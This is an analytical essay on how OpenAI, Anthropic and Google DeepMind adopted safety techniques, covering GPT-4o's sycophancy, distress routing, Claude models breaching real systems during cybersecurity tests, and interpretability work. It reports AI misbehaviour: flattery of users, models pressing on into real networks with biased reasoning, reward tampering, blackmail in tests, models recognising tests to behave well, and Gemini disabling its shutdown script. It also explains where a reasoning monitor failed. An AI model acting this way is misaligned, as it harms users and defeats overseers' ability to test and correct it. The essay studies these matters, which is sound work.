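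OpenAI's release tests missed the change partly because none of them measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. The trial with ordinary users could not make up for this. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and training had just rewarded answers that earn a thumbs-up, so a good result on clicks was weak evidence that the update was an improvement. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

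The only remaining sign of trouble was the expert testers' unease. Management considered holding the update back because of that unease alone, but knew of it only as a vague impression. Nobody had connected it with the earlier discussions of sycophancy. As far as sycophancy was concerned, this was close to a decision by oversight.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company saw that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

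In the emergency, OpenAI used the remedies already available: new instructions and the old model. For the longer term, it added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed itself to blocking a launch over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the trial results looked good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try a model before its release. All three measures follow from the diagnosis.

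OpenAI also promised that users would be able to choose among several default personalities, which fits the diagnosis less well. This helps people who dislike flattery, but the people at most risk from it are probably those who enjoy it, and they could choose a warmer setting. The idea was also older than the crisis. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company had released an irreverent personality called Monday on April 1 as a one-month surprise, and it was already working on others when it withdrew Monday on May 1. It released four more with GPT-5 in August. OpenAI would probably have released them anyway, and the crisis gave it another reason to.

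OpenAI's own account gives only one of the four dates for the sycophancy tests, that of the rollback. Researchers at Anthropic had published test questions for sycophancy in late 2022, so the general technique was more than two years old by then. The dates are equally consistent with OpenAI adopting a ready-made technique and with its staff writing a new test in the week after the rollback, since a basic sycophancy test needs little more than a set of prompts and a way to score the answers. When a technique is this easy to develop, a lab that lacks it before a crisis mostly lacks it because people's attention was elsewhere.

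### Whether the new rule held

In August 2025, after users complained that GPT-5 was too reserved, OpenAI made its default personality warmer, eight days after the model's release. A similarly small personality update had gone wrong in April. This time OpenAI ran its internal sycophancy tests on the update and reported no increase in sycophancy over the previous personality.

OpenAI took longer to act on closely related research into emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. It did not announce until October 27, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that it was adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the new tests for emotional reliance and mental health were not available when the August model launched. That model later passed 51 percent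 of the emotional reliance test and 27 percent of the mental health test. The April crisis had led the company to adopt tests for flattery, the behavior that had embarrassed it, but not for emotional reliance, even though its account of the rollback had mentioned both.

In November, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant even though it did slightly worse than its predecessor on both new tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports a score of 0.883 on mental health, down from 0.944, and 0.945 on emotional reliance, down from 0.986. A small trial with real users also suggested a decline on emotional reliance, though with low statistical confidence, and OpenAI said it was investigating further. The release was defensible because the new model was still much better than the August version. But OpenAI did not state what score would have stopped the launch,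 so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests could have blocked it or only informed the decision.

OpenAI had also promised to announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations. It has announced many small changes of tone since then. Its notes on changes to the tone of ChatGPT's fast models in January and March 2026 give no sycophancy results, although OpenAI may have tested for sycophancy without reporting the results. OpenAI cut the models' thinking time on January 10, 2026, but its notes first mention the cut in an entry dated February 4, which adds that OpenAI had lowered another setting by accident.

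The tests remained, as did part of the promise to announce changes. The best evidence that a model's behavior can stop a launch at OpenAI came much later, in September 2026, when the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in alignment tests.

### The router's second job

GPT-5 came with a router, a program that sends each message to either a fast model or a reasoning model. A reasoning model works through a question in text before it replies, which makes it slower and more expensive to run. OpenAI wanted the router to replace a confusing menu of models. William Falcon, the founder of Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that people had been combining models this way since around 2018.

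In late August 2025, the parents of an American teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, while the press was also linking other deaths to long conversations with chatbots. According to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*, OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help. About a week after the suit, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would soon also send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. The post does not mention the lawsuit and describes the work as already under way, so the connection between them is inferred from timing.

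OpenAI argued for reasoning models on the grounds that it had trained them with deliberative alignment, a method its researchers had published in December 2024. The method teaches a model the rules directly, in three steps, whereas older methods leave the model to infer them from many examples of good and bad answers.

1. Developers give a reasoning model a request together with the text of the relevant safety rules. The model writes out its reasoning, referring to the rules, and then answers. A second model, which also has the rules, scores the results, and the developers keep the good ones.
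2. The developers delete the rules from the prompts and train the model on the reasoning and answers that remain. It learns to recall the rules and reason from them without having them in front of it.
3. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the second model supplies a reward signal by scoring new answers against the rules.

OpenAI said its tests showed that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. Both are useful, but neither is specific to distress. Someone with delusions may ask for nothing that the rules forbid, and the model has to notice from indirect signs that something is wrong. A method that teaches rules also helps only with what the rules cover. In October, OpenAI revised its Model Spec to say more explicitly that models should not affirm ungrounded beliefs that may relate to distress and should pay closer attention to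 indirect signs of suicide risk.

OpenAI later published the share of test answers that did not break its policies, which allows a rough check on how well the technique suited the problem. The scores for the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 models come from the GPT-5.1 addendum, and those for GPT-5.2 come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025).

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant (August) | 0.251 | 0.688 |
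| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.466 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5 Instant (October) | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.883 | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.684 | 0.785 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.995 | 0.938 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.915 | 0.955 |

"Instant" models are the fast models and "Thinking" models are the reasoning models. The mental health test covers signs of delusions, psychosis and mania. The reasoning model that was to receive distressed users in September did better on this test than the fast model of the time, but it still failed more than half of the cases. It did much better on the two tests for self-harm, the subject closest to the lawsuit, scoring 0.959 and 0.979 compared with 0.893 and 0.858 for the fast model. Routing was therefore a reasonable first response to the danger that led to the lawsuit, but a poor response to delusions. OpenAI probably could not have known this when it announced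 the routing, since it created the mental health test for its October update.

The scores don't describe ordinary conversations, because OpenAI built the tests from cases that its earlier models had handled badly. The scores also changed over time. The August model's score for emotional reliance is 0.507 in one document and 0.688 in another. The software developer Simon Willison complained that OpenAI gives almost no detail about what the tests contain.

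### A purpose-built replacement

On October 3, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5 Instant trained to recognize and respond to distress. OpenAI said the new version handled such conversations as well as the reasoning model and answered faster. The company began sending distressed users to GPT-5 Instant instead, so the reasoning models had handled these conversations for a month at most.

The replacement was developed in roughly the usual order, with the problem first. OpenAI says it defined the kinds of harm, measured them, checked the definitions with outside clinicians, retrained the model and measured again. More than 170 clinicians helped, for instance by writing ideal responses and rating the models' answers. They agreed with one another on whether an answer was acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of the time, which limits how precise any such test can be. Some of this work began before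 the lawsuit. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, it said it was working on better tests for mental and emotional distress.

OpenAI addressed the same problem first with a ready-made technique and then with a purpose-built one. It could announce the router immediately in September because the router was already running, and the router covered the period until the retrained model was ready. Having a ready-made solution did not stop people from looking for a better one, so this case is more favorable to such solutions than the garbage can model suggests.

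The crisis also produced indicators, which in Kingdon's account often come before a problem gets attention. In October, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent showed possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Based on that spring's figure of 500 million weekly users, 0.15 percent would be 750,000 people. The estimates are uncertain because such conversations are rare and hard to detect. But they gave the company figures to track after the press lost interest, and the new tests became a standard part of its safety testing.

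### Why the router went away

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of ChatGPT's free version and Go, its cheapest subscription, to reasoning models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarizes WIRED's report on the change. A source familiar with the matter told WIRED that the automatic switching had reduced ChatGPT's number of daily users, a key measure of success for OpenAI, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer.

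The router had changed how people used the product. Shortly after its launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the share of free users using reasoning models had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7 to 24 percent. The Decoder adds that reasoning models cost OpenAI more to run, which gave the company another motive to use them less. OpenAI said that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and its release notes described the change as a way to maximize choice. The company kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers and said it might restore it for free users once the technology had improved.

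None of these reasons concerns safety. OpenAI's only safety argument was that losing distress routing was acceptable because the new fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety tests. Whether it did depends on which model it is compared with. It scored higher on mental health than the reasoning model released alongside it, but slightly lower on emotional reliance and on self-harm, where OpenAI reported 0.938 against 0.963. Compared with the previous fast model, it improved on mental health and self-harm and slipped very slightly on emotional reliance. OpenAI listed emotional reliance in the model's system card among the areas where the new models had especially improved, but this was true only of the reasoning model.

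The withdrawal probably reduced safety less than it first appears. OpenAI had already been routing distressed users to a fast model since October, and free users now had a fast model by default. But a routing system could still have sent users to whichever model scored best on the particular risk. In November, OpenAI had named routing to safer models as a possible further safeguard.

The episode also shows a drawback of attaching a safety measure to a product feature. OpenAI built the router to simplify its menu, and the router lost most of its users when it apparently hurt engagement. If no adequate replacement had been ready, managers would have had to choose between a safeguard and a commercial target, and the safeguard's backers would have been arguing for a feature that many users disliked.

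### Parental controls

OpenAI announced parental controls in the same post as the distress routing and released them on September 29, 2025. They too were ready-made, or nearly so. OpenAI said it had begun building more ways for families to use ChatGPT together "earlier this year", without giving a month. The crisis seems to have led OpenAI to set a deadline, since it promised the controls within a month and released them on time.

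The parental controls seem to combine two purposes. After a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent may receive a warning if OpenAI's system and its human reviewers find signs of a serious safety risk. The parent can also turn off memory, which stops ChatGPT from drawing on earlier conversations. These features relate to the dangers that the lawsuit raised. The controls for image generation and for using a teenager's chats in training have little to do with those dangers and would belong in any family version of the product.

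The controls also depend on a teenager agreeing to link accounts. OpenAI addressed this gap in January 2026, when it began using a model to estimate from a person's account and habits whether they are under 18. It automatically applies the protections to anyone the model estimates is under 18.

The four dates are better documented for the techniques of September 2025 than for the sycophancy tests. OpenAI had published deliberative alignment nine months earlier and had launched the router less than four weeks earlier. By May 2 it had publicly connected ChatGPT's behavior with mental health and emotional reliance, and the lawsuit and surrounding press coverage created the occasion for a decision. OpenAI did not say in its posts who proposed using the router for distress, so that person is missing from the record. A lead of four weeks would prove little alone. The case for the garbage can reading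 rests on the fact that OpenAI had built and launched the router for something else.

### When Claude models entered real systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic responded by reviewing records of its own cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model tries to find information hidden on a simulated network, and Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review began on July 23 and that the company stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day, it had found three incidents, among 141,006 test runs, in which a Claude model had entered the systems of a real organization. A later search found a fourth,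 from January.

The focusing event had happened at another company. Anthropic had no indicator to reveal its own incidents, because it generally reviewed only a sample of test records after the fact. It received no feedback either. The two affected organizations it had managed to reach by July 30 had not noticed anything.

Anthropic then changed its definition of the problem within weeks. On July 30, it said that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left the partner's environment with an open internet connection, and the models had believed that the systems they reached were part of the exercise. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped once it realized its target was real.

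By September, Anthropic had studied the records more closely. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it identified two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Researchers had also restarted the models from various points in the records to see whether they would act differently. The newest model's decision to stop was partly luck, since it carried on in most of the repeated runs. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have relied on what the models had written to make such strong claims about what they believed.

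The change in definition matters because an operational failure calls for sealed test environments and better monitoring, while misalignment calls for changes to how Anthropic trains its models. The change also affects the second of the four dates. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the open connection before July 23, but the company had described milder forms of both faults in earlier system cards. For example, a model in a simulated business found excuses for fixing prices after calling the practice unethical. In Kingdon's terms, the faults were conditions until the incidents made them problems.

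### What was new in the response

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) gives enough detail to separate what the company had before July from what it added.

| Area | Before the incidents | Added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking dangerous actions as they happen | Standard on released models, deliberately absent from cybersecurity tests | A new system for tests, and a modified version for riskier training tasks |
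| Reviewing records afterwards | Internal coding agents, and samples of test records | Most other internal use of AI agents |
| Isolating test environments | Reliance mainly on correct configuration | Stronger isolation for high-risk tests, and checks before tests begin |
| Outside testers | No common set of practices described | Practices that each tester of models with reduced safeguards must commit to |
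| Quality of training tasks | A month-long freeze and overhaul in April | Stricter criteria for dismissing a warning |
| Tests before release | Milder forms of both faults already reported | Tests aimed at both faults, including a faulty exercise with no permitted solution |

Anthropic built the blocking system for tests within about a month. The software is new but uses a familiar technique, since the company's released models already ran with automated filters that read inputs and outputs and stop prohibited activity. Anthropic found that the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents it had studied in depth, and that the filters supervising its coding product in autonomous use would have blocked two of them.

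Anthropic therefore already had a working remedy, its filters, and had switched them off on purpose because testers need to know what a model can do without safeguards. It assumed that the sealed environment made this safe, and it had nothing to replace the filters if the seal failed. Anthropic admitted that its security work had missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all."

That security work had begun in April, when the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new features. It had judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses, and no public crisis had forced the decision. The April freeze on training tasks began for similar reasons. Anthropic had found that many of these tasks could reward a model for cheating, and that new ones were arriving faster than reviewers could deal with the warnings. It stopped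 all changes for about a month, rebuilt the system and found faults in more than 10 percent of the tasks. This is close to what one would try based on the 1972 simulation, where people finish their work once new choices stop arriving. Both episodes count against the idea that labs act only after a scandal, though Anthropic described them in detail only when it had incidents to explain.

The incidents also gave the April overhaul a new justification. Anthropic suspected that flawed training tasks had contributed to the models' behavior, and tested this by training a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating or could have done so. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward, and it misbehaved more than any of the public Anthropic models tested. The experiment supports the general claim that rewarding cheating makes models more dangerous, but it doesn't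 show that rewarding cheating caused the July incidents. The later assessment found no single root cause for the biased reasoning.

Anthropic found that in a simulated version of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The company believes the improvement came from updated training tasks, including some designed to teach good behavior. If so, the alignment part of its response largely continued work it was already doing. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test, so the figures may not carry over to real situations.

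Anthropic tested one of the newer tools, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, against the incidents. It would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. The system that blocks actions as they happen caught the same behavior reliably. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, investigate with access to records and staff. Until METR reports, this account of what was old and what was new relies on Anthropic's own statements.

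Anthropic also used the incidents to support a much larger proposal, a verifiable agreement among AI developers to slow the development of the most capable models. It argued that safety research needs time to catch up. Safety research may well need that time, but the incidents are only loosely connected to that argument. By Anthropic's own account, they would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and the company could have checked that with the agreement of its testing partner alone.

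## Techniques waiting for a use: the case of interpretability

OpenAI's router and Anthropic's filters were already running in products when a crisis led the companies to use them for a second purpose. Other techniques, such as interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, spend years in papers and research code before they reach products. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It classed 24 percent of them as mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior through its internal computations. Only research on human feedback had a larger share, at 39 percent, and that research had already made chatbots more useful through RLHF.

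Interpretability had no comparable use. In 2024, Anthropic researchers located concepts such as deception and power-seeking inside a medium-sized model and changed its behavior by strengthening or weakening them. According to Delaney and colleagues, the researchers acknowledged showing only that the approach could plausibly help with safety.

### How ideas survive without a problem

According to *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016), Kingdon argued that such stocks of ideas exist because attention moves quickly from one problem to the next, while a workable solution takes years to develop. Anyone who waits for the problem before starting work will probably be too late. Kingdon compared entrepreneurs to surfers waiting for a big wave, which they can ride but not create.

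While they wait, backers "soften up" their community. They propose an idea, hear objections, revise it and propose it again, until specialists who once found it strange accept it as a normal option. In the University of Utah extracts, Kingdon adds that the available ideas change more through new combinations of old elements than through entirely new elements. He also repeats the garbage can model's point that people develop solutions partly to keep their jobs or expand their units.

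Kingdon's main conditions for an idea's survival also apply in AI labs. The idea must be technically feasible, fit the values of the people who judge it, and have a tolerable cost. In a lab, a technique is feasible if it works on a full-sized model. The relevant values are researchers' views about what counts as good science and managers' views about what the company is for. The lab must also be willing to accept the computing power, staff time and any launch delay that the technique requires. An idea can meet all three conditions without solving an important problem, so capable people can build up a large stock of unused techniques.

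### Instrument constituencies

Kingdon wrote more about the entrepreneur than about the groups that keep a solution alive between opportunities. In *How Solutions Chase Problems* (2016), Béland and Howlett fill this gap with the instrument constituency, a concept from Jan-Peter Voss and Arno Simons. An instrument constituency is a network of academics, consultants, officials, businesses and others committed to the same policy tool. They need not share political beliefs or agree about which problem the tool should solve.

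One of the two cases is pension privatization. In the early 1980s, Chile's military government replaced public pensions with privately managed savings accounts. Economists who admired the Chilean model promoted it abroad, often regardless of what was wrong with a country's existing pensions. The World Bank backed the idea in 1994, and supporters of privatization presented it as a response to worries about aging populations. José Piñera, a former Chilean minister, lobbied for it in countries as different as Kazakhstan and the United States. Fewer governments adopted such accounts after the mid-2000s, and the 2008 financial crisis made it harder to win support for the idea, but individual experts and think tanks kept promoting it.

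Béland and Howlett say they aimed to show that such constituencies exist, not to make a strict causal argument. Their cases are all tools that many governments adopted, so the cases cannot show how often a devoted constituency fails. In *Instrument constituencies and public policy-making* (2017), Béland, Howlett and Mukherjee add that the same people can belong to both a constituency and a group of experts concerned with a particular problem. This overlap is likely in AI safety, where someone may study a model's internals both because they enjoy it and because they fear deceptive models.

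A constituency can do harm even if its tool works. Piross (2024), in *Instrument constituencies in the policy process*, warns of "oversupply", in which experts concentrate on one tool and may pay less attention to alternatives. Piross also reviewed 17 case studies to ask what evidence would distinguish a constituency from an ordinary community of experts. Conferences and shared publications are weak evidence, because every field has them. Backers keeping the tool but changing the problem it is meant to solve is much stronger evidence. In Mexico, for example, a program of payments for ecosystem services began with environmental aims and later turned to relieving poverty. Serious discussion of alternatives is evidence that a group is not a constituency.

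Interpretability shows some obvious signs of having a lobby. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several nonprofits and universities including MIT and Harvard. But the paper is about what the field could not yet do, and a group lobbying for a technique would not usually publicize its limits.

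Delaney and colleagues counted 19 papers on interpretability, one on "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can test remedies) and none on controlling models that a lab does not trust. This is some evidence of oversupply, but the count covers only published work, and interpretability is relatively harmless to publish. The count may also reflect one company's history more than the whole industry's, since Anthropic produced 12 of the 17 interpretability papers in another count in the same study. Labs may also have neglected the other topics for different reasons, such as a lack of commercial benefit.

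### Autoencoders, probes and steering

When a language model processes text, each of its layers represents each word or part of a word as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. Researchers separate the concepts with a tool called a sparse autoencoder, which they build and use in four steps.

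1. They run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one layer.
2. They train a small second network to turn each list of activations, x, into a much longer list, f, and then to rebuild the original from it. Some of Google DeepMind's autoencoders have about 131,000 entries in f.
3. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λS, where x̂ is the rebuilt list, S measures how many entries of f are in use, and λ sets how heavily to penalize them. The penalty forces nearly all entries to zero for any given word, so the network has to describe each moment with a few active entries.
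4. For each entry, or "feature", they look at the passages that activate it most strongly and try to name what the passages have in common. Often another language model writes the description, and researchers check it by asking the model to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new passages.

Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to find. This is its main attraction, since it might turn up something nobody thought to look for.

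To build a probe, researchers choose a concept, collect examples with and without it, such as harmful and harmless requests, and record the model's activations, x, on each. They then fit a vector of weights, w, with one weight per activation, and a constant, b, so that the score w·x + b is high for one group and low for the other. Running the probe on new text takes very little compute, because the model has already computed the activations and only the weighted sum remains.

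The autoencoder can discard information that a probe could use. Suppose a layer has just three activations, with values 3, 4 and 0.5, and the autoencoder has learned features for only the first two. It rebuilds the list as 3, 4 and 0. If only the third activation separates harmful requests from harmless ones, a probe on the original activations can still tell them apart, but a classifier that relies on the autoencoder can't.

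Both tools read activations, whereas steering changes them. In the simplest method, researchers take two prompts that differ in one respect and subtract the activations for one from those for the other. The result is a "steering vector", a direction they can add to or subtract from the model's activations while it writes. An autoencoder's features also provide directions for steering, which researchers hoped would be cleaner.

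### Google DeepMind looks for a nail

In an early progress update, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Both goals were about the tool itself rather than a problem it could solve. The team mostly measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations with a given number of active features. It later concluded that it had no idea how to use this measure to learn what autoencoders were good for.

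In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, all from that team, tested autoencoders in a different way. They reasoned that autoencoders should already make something new possible if they were eventually going to help with ambitious tasks. They compared autoencoders with ordinary probes on a practical task, detecting whether a user wants something harmful.

The team worked with Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small Google model. They took harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. They wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into complying. They also made harmless prompts that look harmful, such as ones that ask only how many words a dangerous request contains. This gave 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 similar ones for checking. Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises that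 had not appeared in training.

Smith and colleagues expected the probe to do better on familiar prompts, since it learns directly from labeled examples. They thought the autoencoder might do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental differences between datasets.

The autoencoder features did worse than the probe. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 means that every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one, the probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A classifier using the best single feature could not fit the training examples. One using about 20 features did nearly perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. Probes trained on the rebuilt activations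 scored less than 0.002 lower than probes trained on the originals for familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones, so the autoencoder was discarding relevant information, as in the toy example.

The autoencoders did help the team find flaws in its datasets, a use it had not set out to test. One of the features that best separated the harmful and harmless datasets seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions and the harmful one contained only instructions, so a classifier could have scored well by spotting questions. The team corrected this and similar flaws before running the comparison, so the probe that outperformed the autoencoders had also benefited from them. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which covered many more datasets, found that simple methods could also detect such flaws, and that adding autoencoders to standard methods brought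 no consistent improvement.

Smith and colleagues wrote, "In some sense, we have a hammer and are looking for a nail." They could not say whether the problem was the autoencoders, the task or the idea that "harmful intent" is one concept inside the model. They changed their plans because other groups had also reported disappointing results for removing knowledge from models and for steering them, and clear successes were rare. Their own result would not have been enough. The team cut back its basic research on autoencoders, kept them as one tool among several, and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

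Other evidence mostly points the same way. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of the true features in artificial data where those features were known. A partial exception is an Anthropic study that Smith and colleagues had discussed in their report. It found a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting biology-related misuse when the classifier used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Other researchers found that this approach does not consistently beat a more elaborate kind of probe.

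### What a winning probe is worth

Smith and colleagues were surprised at how well the probe did, and expected that labs could already use probes in many ways to monitor frontier models with little compute. A probe fits Kingdon's conditions very well because it is easy to build, takes almost no compute to run, and does a job that managers already want done. It is also much less exciting to work on than a method meant to reveal everything a model is thinking.

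A probe that scores almost perfectly in tests is not yet a working monitor. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches every harmful request but also flags one harmless request in 1,000. Among a million requests, it would flag 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so ten out of eleven alarms would be false. Attackers would also look for wording that the probe misses. A lab that already runs text classifiers on inputs and outputs has to decide whether a probe adds enough to replace them or work alongside them. The test at Google DeepMind is a strong reason to try probes in products, but it was research rather than an example of adoption.

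### Models that suspect a test

A problem with pre-release testing gave interpretability a clearer use. In 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, including some that tempt a model to do things like blackmail an executive. The rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly fallen to zero, according to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organization that also tested the model, could not rule out that test recognition partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

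More realistic tests would help, but it is hard to write a fictional scenario that a capable model will always take for real. Researchers who work with a model's internals could instead leave the test as it was and weaken the model's internal signal that it was being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes this work in both single scenarios and longer conversations with an automated auditor.

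Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that internal features representing something like "this is artificial" became active when the model read emails designed to provoke blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Google DeepMind puts the rate of misaligned behavior after steering at roughly 8 percent. Even then, the model behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

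The 8 percent figure is an imperfect measure of how the model would behave in real use, because changing activations can have side effects that may themselves cause misbehavior. Google DeepMind also notes that several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to blackmail anyone, so the result depends on the choice of vector. Still, the experiment shows that the original zero was unreliable, which is useful to a lab deciding how far to trust its own tests.

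The most effective vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Autoencoders did no better, despite years of effort and the hope that they would find cleaner directions. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses this result as a main argument for trying simple methods first. But Anthropic had also compared the model's internal representations at different stages of training, and concluded that its recognition of tests had grown more salient. This comparison is closer to discovery than to control, and Google DeepMind still recommends autoencoders for discovery.

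Steering did not fully solve the problem of models recognizing tests. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, also recognized the blackmail tests and two similar ones. Anthropic chose not to publish the full results because it did not trust them to represent the model's behavior in real emergencies. Willison quotes the relevant passage from the model's system card. Anthropic has thus responded to unreliable tests both by looking inside the model and by giving the tests less weight.

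By 2026 Google DeepMind had moved most of its effort away from autoencoders, while Anthropic, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the company's methods, trained one on Claude Mythos Preview and used it to examine the model's behavior. The features it found included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Cost may explain part of the difference. Training an autoencoder is expensive, but using one that a lab already has is easy, and Google DeepMind itself advises researchers to use complex tools they already have. Labs still need such tools. In September 2026, when Anthropic reassessed the incidents in which its models entered real systems, it conceded that it had trusted too much in what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

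### Did the problem choose the tool?

The four dates are more complete for this case than for the sycophancy tests or the router. Anthropic could change a model's behavior through its internal features by 2024. The zero score made test recognition urgent in 2025, and the audit before release gave Anthropic an occasion to use the technique. Jack Lindsey, who led the team that did the steering, brought the technique into the audit. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* already lists him at Anthropic in January 2025. The technique was ready before the problem became urgent, and one of its backers was present, as the garbage can reading predicts.

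Google DeepMind's essay gives two accounts of how the work began. In the opening example, Anthropic's tests had failed, and the interpretability researchers, who had the right skills, chose a good problem. A later passage, which draws on information from Lindsey, describes a less deliberate start. The team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards treating its situation as real use, and found that it blackmailed more. The accounts are compatible, but they differ on whether the researchers started from a broken test or from an experiment they wanted to try.

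In either version, the match was not accidental. Researchers had long justified interpretability partly by saying that it might reveal whether a model was being deceptive, and a model behaving differently under test is a closely related problem. The streams were therefore connected from the start, more closely than in the case of OpenAI's router, which had been built to simplify a menu. Interpretability's backers had prepared a general capability for a general worry, and a specific problem then arose that suited it. The problem also had some influence on which technique was used, since a simple vector suited it better than the tool on which the field had spent the most effort.

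Sparse autoencoders come closer to the pattern that Piross describes, because the tool stayed the same while its purpose changed. Their backers first hoped to find a complete set of the model's true concepts. They then tried autoencoders as classifiers, as a way to remove knowledge and as a source of steering vectors, and later recommended them for cleaning datasets and making unexpected discoveries. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared them with the simplest alternative and reported where they lost, although the researchers admitted in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Supporters of pension privatization did not usually run and publish such trials. A comparison between classifiers gives a clear score, whereas the effects of a pension reform take decades to appear and remain open to dispute. Where a lab can run such comparisons,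 a weak tool's supporters have a harder time protecting it.

The researchers stayed together when their tool disappointed. Google DeepMind's essay argues that people with interpretability skills can have the most impact by looking for important problems that suit those skills, whether or not the work still counts as interpretability. They are what the 1972 article calls "decision makers looking for work". The advice is sensible, since people do best what they know how to do, but they may see too many problems as requiring a look inside a model. To guard against this, the team has a rule of trying the simplest methods first, which it calls method minimalism.

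The team followed the rule when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else. The model then complied every time, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

### The case for research without a use

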